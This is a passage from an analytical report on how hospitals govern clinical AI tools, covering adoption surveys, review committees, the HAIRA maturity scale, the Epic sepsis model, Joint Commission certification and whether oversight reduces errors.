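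Other differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap. Hospitals that got predictive AI from the maker of their record system were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be early adopters, rather than planning to adopt, than hospitals that used only other sources. They may have switched on what their supplier offered. Ownership also mattered, as only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used built-in generative AI in 2024, while 51.4% planned to within a year. The analysis adjusts for both factors, but hospitals in one chain may share a committee and a launch date, so one decision to wait at headquarters could be counted as separate decisions by many hospitals.

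The one-check group is also small, at about a tenth of predictive AI users, and it isn't obvious why doing one check should go with faster adoption than doing none, so I put less weight on the 12-point difference than on the table's top row. By my calculation, nearly a quarter of the predictive AI users that had already adopted generative AI did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models. It seems unlikely that these hospitals reviewed their new AI scribes more carefully than their old risk scores.

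### What research centres report

The best evidence on committees for language models comes from a much smaller and richer group. Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, report a July and August 2024 survey of leaders of medical research centres funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of 36 centres, 28 had a formal committee or task force overseeing generative AI, seven had none and one respondent was unsure.

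That is 78% of the 36 centres that completed the survey, but the researchers had invited 64. If none of the other 28 had a committee, the share would be 44%. Fifteen respondents also answered only for a research centre, not its hospital, so some of these committees may never review a tool meant for patients.

Some committees drew on a narrow range of people. Senior leaders took part in decisions at 94% of the centres, while nurses, patients and community representatives rarely did. At the centres without a formal committee, patients and community representatives took no part. Thirteen centres involved an ethicist, and ten involved an ethics committee.

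Half of the centres had tested their language models for invented statements, and seven of the 36 had done no evaluation of deployed models. Some of those seven may not have deployed any, since three-quarters of all the centres were still experimenting and the survey didn't separate live tools from ones in development. The share of ordinary hospitals that had tested for invented statements was probably lower, because the survey covered the country's leading research centres.

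Interviews give a better idea of what lies behind a "yes" on a survey form. Nong, Hamasha and colleagues (2024), in *How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools*, spoke to 17 people at 13 academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes the three approaches they found:

- **Well-defined:** the centre has explicit, thorough procedures for reviewing and evaluating models.
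- **Emerging:** the centre is adapting procedures it already had for decision support or the record system.
- **Interpersonal:** one person decides which models to use, with no consistent requirement to evaluate them.

A centre where one informatics chief decides everything could report a "designated senior executive" in the national survey and look well governed. The interviews predate most hospital use of language models, and some of these centres have surely changed since. Thirteen centres are too few to show how common each approach is.

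*Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), a companion paper based on the same interviews, reports that only four of the 13 centres made bias or equity a priority in governing their models. Most interviewees thought of bias as a property of the model, such as lower accuracy for one group. One described a model meant to identify patients likely to miss appointments so that the clinic could double-book their slots. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, it could do harm, because the patients it identified often lacked transport or needed a wheelchair and would suffer most if they arrived for a double-booked slot. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated this model for bias without having considered this harm.

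### Large systems and small hospitals

In 2024, the hospitals with the fewest staff to review AI were the least likely to use it. The first column of figures below comes from Chang and colleagues and the second from Everson and colleagues. A critical access hospital has about 25 beds or fewer and is usually remote.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in the record, 2024 | Used generative AI in the record, 2024 |
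|---|---|---|
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 42% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 27% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 39% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| Critical access | 50% | 24% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 35% |

Belonging to a hospital system mattered more than size. A 20-bed hospital in a large system can use the system's committee, data scientists and contracts, while an independent hospital with 150 beds has to find its own.

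By 2025, part of this gap was smaller for generative AI than for predictive AI. Critical access hospitals were still about 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment for other characteristics, but Richwine and colleagues found no clear difference for generative AI. Hospitals in a health system were 24 points ahead of independent ones for predictive AI and 16 points ahead for generative AI. A small hospital can adopt an AI scribe more easily than a predictive model because a scribe mainly needs a microphone and a subscription, not years of well-organised data.

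The ability to check these tools does not appear to have spread in the same way. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals, urban hospitals and those in health systems were more likely to evaluate predictive models for accuracy and bias. An earlier national study, summarised in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, found local evaluation more common among hospitals with high operating margins and those that had built their own models. A small hospital that skipped predictive AI and started with an AI scribe has had no earlier models to practise checking.

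Interviewees at the academic centres worried about this. One said that smaller hospitals "typically just take the vendor package". Another had heard a community hospital describe using analytical tools as supplied, with no local evaluation, and said "they just can't" do more. These are outsiders' impressions of smaller hospitals, but the interviewees also acknowledged limits at their own centres. The review at one well-known centre depended on half of a statistician's time and part of two colleagues' time.

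*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) predicts that following the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance will require substantial new investment, with continuous monitoring among the most demanding parts. Monitoring won't cost a small hospital much less than a large one, because the precision of a sample depends mainly on how many notes are in it. To detect the same error rate, a hospital that produces 500 notes a month needs to read about as many as one that produces 20,000.

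### A scale for comparing hospitals

Most published advice on governing AI assumes the hospital is a large academic centre. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews this advice and uses it to build a five-level scale, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA). The abstract gives the number of frameworks reviewed as 35, but the results list 29. According to the paper, only six of those 29 covered how to evaluate and choose an outside product, which is the main task for a hospital that buys its tools.

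HAIRA covers seven areas, from the committee itself to monitoring. Three of them show how the levels differ:

| Level | Committee | Evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | None; existing leaders decide | Relies on vendors' claims, with basic acceptance tests | Waits for users to report problems |
| 2. Defined | Basic committee with clinical and IT members | Structured tests and written criteria for choosing vendors | Regular reviews with basic measures |
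| 3. Established | Several disciplines, with defined roles | Independent validation, including for bias | Set measures and thresholds for action |
| 4. Advanced | An executive AI officer and specialist subcommittees | Prospective studies | Real-time, with automatic alerts |
| 5. Leading | A centre that influences industry standards | Studies across several centres | Predicts problems in advance |

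A hospital's level is the highest one at which it meets the minimum in every area. A hospital with an excellent committee and careful testing but no live monitoring stays at Level 2. Hussein and colleagues defend this rule by comparison with other safety-critical work, where one missing control can make the others ineffective. That reasoning applies well to a scribe, since a vendor's update can make a good initial test irrelevant. The rule is less useful for showing progress, because a hospital could improve in six areas without changing its level.

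The paper calls Level 2 the "ideal minimum" for any health system that uses AI, but it also links Level 3 to "production deployment", so it may be unclear which level applies to a hospital already using an AI scribe. Departments can score themselves separately, and a radiology department may score two levels above the rest of its hospital.

No national survey has placed hospitals on this scale, but the 2024 data allow a rough guess. Level 3 requires a committee with the right to decide, internal validation that includes fairness, and live monitoring. About 47% of hospitals that used predictive AI did all three of the survey's checks for most or all of their models, which is roughly 36% of all hospitals. The share at Level 3 must have been lower, since some of those hospitals had no committee or one that could only advise. The survey has no figures that would allow a similar guess for language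 models.

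## Whether the committees stop bad tools, and at what cost

National surveys count committees but not their decisions. A few health systems have published some of their decisions, though each counts something different. UW Health's ten deployments include new versions of models it already used. It turned down one model before launch because the model performed too poorly, according to Liao and colleagues, who give no review times. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, report that Duke was managing 52 models, which it had started adding in January 2021. That figure doesn't show how many Duke refused. CommonSpirit's 17 refusals and 260 active tools come closest to a tally of decisions, but they don't show what was wrong with the 17 tools it refused.

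Stanford's account is the most detailed. By early 2024 its data science team had completed first-stage assessments of six proposed tools:

| Proposed tool | Patients affected a year | Financial projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better documentation and coding of hospital stays | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Went ahead |
| Coronary calcium estimates from CT scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | No decision reported |
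| Detection of sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside money | Did not go ahead |
| Screening for blocked leg arteries | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Went ahead |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside money | Did not go ahead |
| Screening for heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside money | Did not go ahead |

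Callahan and colleagues explain why the three projects stopped. The heart attack tool would have reached too few patients to justify its cost, and the cancer tool needed full-time nurses to contact patients. The sepsis tool would have needed outside funding because the cost of the cases it missed would be so high relative to the benefit from those it caught. Stanford doesn't require a tool to pay for itself, but the three that stopped were the only ones that couldn't. The coding tool went ahead even though the ethics review had warned that it could raise patients' bills. These decisions show that Stanford's process can stop a project, but they are weaker evidence that it stops unsafe ones, because money played a part in all three.

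By the paper's figures, the team could complete one assessment a month with two under way at once, so each took roughly two months. A tool that needs all three stages uses three of the year's twelve assessments, so the team could fully assess about four tools a year. At that rate, 260 tools would take 65 years. Stanford therefore exempts low-stakes tools, such as transcription of staff video meetings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*.

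Reports from 2025 and 2026 add individual cases. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the health system had been led to expect. City of Hope in California, citing security and privacy, stopped using commercial AI to improve clinical documentation and built its own tool. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI navigator that directed patients to care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had better options, according to Becker's Hospital Review. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) also lists Renown's AI fall cameras.

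Staff would probably have found a fault as frequent as the navigator's before launch if they had tested the tool on a dozen invented patients. It is unclear from Becker's account whether a committee had approved it. Some hospitals also keep tools that disappoint them. John Muir Health in California had pilots with unexpected results and poor adoption, but chose not to retire them because the vendors kept improving the products. Keeping a tool is reasonable if it saves less time than promised, but harder to defend if it makes clinical errors, unless the hospital sets a deadline for the vendor to fix them.

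### What a low refusal rate can mean

If all of CommonSpirit's active tools went through its committee, the committee refused about 6% of proposals. Such a low rate could mean that the committee is careless, or that it is careful and sponsors have learned what it expects.

Screening before the meeting also lowers the figure. At UCI Health, the procurement review comes before the committee, so a vendor that gives poor answers to its questionnaire may never reach the committee. When Stanford's assessors recommend against a tool, they discuss with the sponsor which changes would alter their recommendation, so a proposal that would have failed can come back and pass.

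Some uses of AI are ruled out before anyone submits a proposal. Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, interviewed technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere about uses they rule out. The chief medical information officer at UCI Health, who leads its committee, told Becker's Hospital Review that the "scary part" would be AI working independently without good guardrails. A manager who knows her view is unlikely to propose such an agent, so the committee will have no refusal to record.

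Suppose two hospitals each receive 100 proposals and refuse two. At the first, the other 98 go live unchanged. At the second, sponsors withdraw 30 after the first round of questions, 40 go live with conditions, and 28 go live unchanged. Both hospitals refuse 2% of proposals, but the second committee affects 72 proposals and the first only two.

A committee could publish these counts without naming any vendor. It could also ask a neighbouring hospital's committee to review ten proposals it had approved, without revealing that it had approved them. If the second committee refused four on safety grounds, the first would have to explain why it had approved those four.

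### The Epic sepsis model

Epic built its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

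*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) counts Epic's sepsis model among three well-documented failures of AI in health care and questions how hospitals had evaluated it before using it. The researchers' test needed only old records and a definition of sepsis, so many large hospitals could have run it themselves. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. If Epic was right, each hospital that switched the model on without tuning it had skipped a necessary step that a committee could have asked about.

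Michigan's own hospital had already paused the alerts in April 2020, when Covid patients were setting off too many of them. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported, Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke works to create AI algorithmic oversight* mentions the Michigan result as background to Duke's new committee. But Duke began adding models to its programme in January 2021, five months before the study appeared, so the study can't have been the original reason for the programme.

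Cleveland Clinic expanded its use of a different sepsis product, from the company Bayesian Health, in 2025. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online guide, reports that across more than 760,000 patient encounters the product found 46% more sepsis cases than the clinic's older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. It credits careful local validation for the results. The figures come from the clinic itself and cover only detection, so they don't show whether more patients survived. Still, they suggest hospitals had a better option than keeping a poor alert or giving up on sepsis prediction.

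The closest parallel with a language model is a milder case, in which a model inside Epic drafts replies to patients' messages. Duke researchers studied these drafts and, according to Raths, found that they did well on tone and readability but that some were incomplete. Tools of this kind can spread quickly once staff like them. At UCI Health, software now drafts nearly 40% of messages, and physicians edit the drafts.

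An outside team could also have more trouble exposing a poor drafting tool than a poor sepsis alert, because it would have to read thousands of drafts instead of checking alerts against recorded diagnoses. A bad language model could therefore stay in use longer than the sepsis model did, even though many more hospitals now have committees.

### What Joint Commission certification examines

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began to certify health care organisations for responsible use of AI. The programme is voluntary, and an organisation can apply without being accredited by the Joint Commission. It covers five areas, listed in Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*:

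- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and validation of safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

Hackensack Meridian Health, which has 18 hospitals in New Jersey, earned the first certificate in July 2026. Certification took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive, but the health system had been using its governance framework for four years. A hospital that still has to write its policies would probably take much longer.

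The Joint Commission doesn't certify individual products. A certified hospital could be using a scribe that omits allergies, as long as it has a process for monitoring the scribe. Certification should make monitoring easier, because the hospital needs some kind of register of its AI products and has to track changes to them.

Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who sits on the committee but decided against it, because at a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. Each organisation also decides which tools to review. One official would leave out an AI washing machine in the hospital laundry but would probably include a CT scanner.

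This flexibility helps a rural clinic that wants an ultrasound machine with built-in AI and can't find seven specialists to vet it. But it also lets a large health system choose a narrow scope or a committee with little power. The officials don't describe any requirement that the committee be able to refuse a tool, so the certificate is better evidence that a hospital has organised its review than that the review is strict.

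Hackensack Meridian Health's announcement lists the areas that the Joint Commission evaluated, but not how many tools the health system has refused or how many errors it has found. Organisations pay for certification, and the fee depends on their type and size. A certified hospital could make its certificate more informative by publishing its decisions alongside it.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of committees argue that patients lose out while a useful tool waits for approval. An AI agent that contacts patients before a colonoscopy reduced no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days, according to the American Medical Association. If a hospital spends two months reviewing an agent like that, some patients will miss an examination that could have found a cancer early.

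Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how many bad tools it catches. In an invented example, a committee takes two months to review ten tools. Nine would each help ten patients a month, and the tenth would harm 20 a month for a year before anyone noticed. Because of the delay, 180 patients miss out on help. A review that catches the bad tool prevents harm to 240 patients, but one with only a 50% chance of catching it prevents harm to 120 on average. If help and harm are of equal size, the hospital would do better without the weaker review. A serious injury should count for more than a missed benefit, but a slow, weak review can still do more harm than good, and few hospitals know how often theirs catches a bad tool.

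A fast track reduces the harm from delay because fewer good tools have to wait, and conditional approval reduces it by letting some patients benefit while the committee collects evidence. Policies are also slow to change. The chief clinical informatics officer at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences told TechTarget that a policy is out of date by the time a committee has passed it. This is a good reason to write general rules that staff can apply to new products, rather than to have no rules.

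Some delays have causes other than committees. According to a tool list published by the Maryland Health Care Commission (2025), one health system took seven weeks to extend the ambient scribe Abridge from its outpatient clinics (10 December) to its emergency departments (14 January) and inpatient wards (28 January). Its tool for drafting replies to patients was still in pilots with low uptake, and the system expected Epic to improve the tone and style over the next year. Staff didn't much want that tool yet, so faster committee approval would have made little difference.

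Another objection to slow review is that staff turn to unapproved tools. Stanford responded to ChatGPT's release by building a secure chatbot that all its staff could experiment with. It watched what they used the chatbot for, then built a tool that could also draw on patients' records, and later automated some of the tasks staff kept repeating. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) has no figures on whether unapproved use fell. Even so, a hospital that offers a safe alternative early is more likely to keep patient data out of personal accounts than one that makes staff wait for a full review.

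### Whether approval is a formality

Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said in 2024 that he didn't believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2025). He was concerned that hospitals can't tell whether a tool improves patients' health. If he was right, a committee's approval may be little evidence that a tool helps patients.

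Many hospitals lack the means for thorough testing. More than 90% of health systems have deployed AI from outside companies, but only 44% have a dedicated platform for testing it before rollout, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*. Two clinicians with recordings and a spreadsheet can count the errors in an AI scribe's notes without such a platform, but the hospital has to give them time to do it.

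At Saint-Luc in Brussels, the ethics committee classified the hospital's AI assistant as a practice study, so it could go live without a formal trial protocol. The medical leadership then authorised it collectively, as Griot and colleagues describe. Both decisions were defensible for an optional tool that the hospital was still improving, but neither led to a systematic check of the answers physicians received during the pilot.

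Califf's standard is also higher than many hospital decisions require. The Michigan researchers showed that the sepsis model missed most cases, which was enough to justify turning it off or retraining it, even though they didn't measure whether it saved lives. A committee can often reject a bad tool on evidence too weak to prove that a good one helps patients. Duke rightly puts the burden of proof on a tool's sponsor. In *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, by Hujber, Duke's governance director says "we do not move forward" if it isn't clear whether a tool reduces work without adding errors.

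A committee can also approve a tool without budgeting for the monitoring that keeps it safe, and then it can't expect anyone to do that monitoring. One health system adopted AI tools that move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Each tool then required physician training and new compliance work, and every missed notification carried legal risk. According to Digital Health Insights, the approved business case included none of this. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a single model into clinical work costs more than $200,000.

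### Testing once for many hospitals

An AI scribe sold to 500 hospitals may go through 500 reviews. If each hospital spent 90 hours reading 300 notes, the reviews would take 45,000 hours in total, much of it spent finding the same faults. Small hospitals are least able to do these reviews. In a survey reported by the Advisory Board (2025), large health systems set aside a median of 6.8% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals.

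Hospitals could get better results for less work by pooling their tests. If 100 hospitals using the same version of a scribe each checked 30 notes, each would spend nine hours reading, and together they would have checked 3,000 notes. If none of those notes had a serious error, the upper bound on the average error rate would be about 0.1%. The hospitals would need a common scoring guide and contracts that let them share results.

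But a pooled average can hide one hospital where the scribe does badly, perhaps because its patients speak differently. Thirty clean notes from that hospital would only put an upper bound of about 10% on its error rate. Some duplication is therefore worth keeping, because each hospital would still have to look for local problems, such as a failed connection to the medication list, and check whether its doctors correct the drafts.

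Stanford's data scientists and others support a nationwide network of laboratories that would test AI for health systems. Such a laboratory could test every new version of an AI scribe on the same recordings and publish what got worse. This would help small hospitals most, because they could read the results without negotiating with the vendor. But large academic centres would probably run many of these laboratories, and some of these centres build competing tools or have commercial ties to vendors. The laboratories would need to disclose those interests and publish their methods, and vendors shouldn't be able to choose the laboratory most likely to pass their product.

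The Health AI Partnership offers advice instead of test results. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes its programme of technical assistance and peer learning for safety-net organisations and federally funded health centres. The partnership divides AI adoption into eight decision points, so a clinic can see which decision it is facing and learn from another clinic that has already made it. This would help a clinic that doesn't know what to ask a vendor, but it would help less with an AI scribe that fails once in 500 notes, because somebody would still have to read the notes.

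*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* suggests that hospitals work with specialty societies, which know more about tools for their own field. A national society of surgeons could keep an expert on every kind of surgical software, which a 25-bed hospital can't do. The most practical arrangement for a small hospital would be a shared test of each version of a tool, advice from a support network and a few hours of local checking each month.

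### Whether committees mainly protect the hospital

A sceptic may suspect that hospitals value a committee's minutes, forms and signatures mainly as a defence in court. The surgical white paper recommends a governance committee as part of a plan to reduce potential harm to institutions as well as to patients and clinicians. A hospital that cares mostly about its own liability might ask vendors for indemnities and certificates, tell doctors that they are responsible for every draft, and never count the errors in those drafts.

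Protecting patients and limiting legal liability often require the same work. A hospital that tests an AI scribe and switches it off when it fails protects its patients and also has a stronger defence if it is sued. The two aims conflict over whether to keep written error counts. A hospital might avoid them for legal reasons, but a committee needs them to tell whether an update has made the scribe worse.

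One way to judge a committee's purpose is to check whether its files record error counts, complaints and changes to the conditions of approval after launch. These records could protect patients, though a plaintiff's lawyer might also use some of them. If the files end with the approval form, they mostly document that the committee asked questions. The white paper recommends periodic audits to catch unexpected changes in performance.

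### Whether errors fall

Neither the hospitals' own accounts nor the national surveys link committees to fewer errors or better outcomes for patients. Black Book Research's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a press release about a survey of some 650 hospital leaders, makes the nearest claim, that hospitals with formal AI governance were more than twice as likely to see a financial return within 12 months. This may be because well-run hospitals are better at both governance and projects. A financial return also doesn't measure safety. Stanford's coding tool, for example, could pay for itself partly by raising patients' bills.

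Research on governance has concentrated on how to design it, so hospitals can find much more advice on setting up a committee than on finding out whether it works. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), a systematic review, found 19 frameworks, six of them from primary studies. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) describes an earlier review of 25 frameworks for putting clinical AI into use, of which 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

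Comparing reported errors at hospitals with and without committees would be misleading. A hospital whose committee reads 100 notes a month will report more errors than one that checks none, even if its tools are safer. Hospitals with committees also tend to be larger and to have more technical staff, which could reduce errors even if the committee had no effect.

A large health system could run a fairer study by introducing the same review process at its hospitals in random order. Outside reviewers would check a sample of signed notes at every hospital, including hospitals still waiting for a committee. The study would need more than the 4,700 notes per group that a scribe trial would need to detect a fall in serious errors from 1% to 0.5%, because notes from the same hospital tend to resemble one another. A single hospital could make a cheaper comparison between tools its committee reviewed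 and tools that arrived in software updates without review. The two groups would differ in other ways, but if the reviewed tools made as many errors as the unreviewed ones, the committee would have reason to change how it works.
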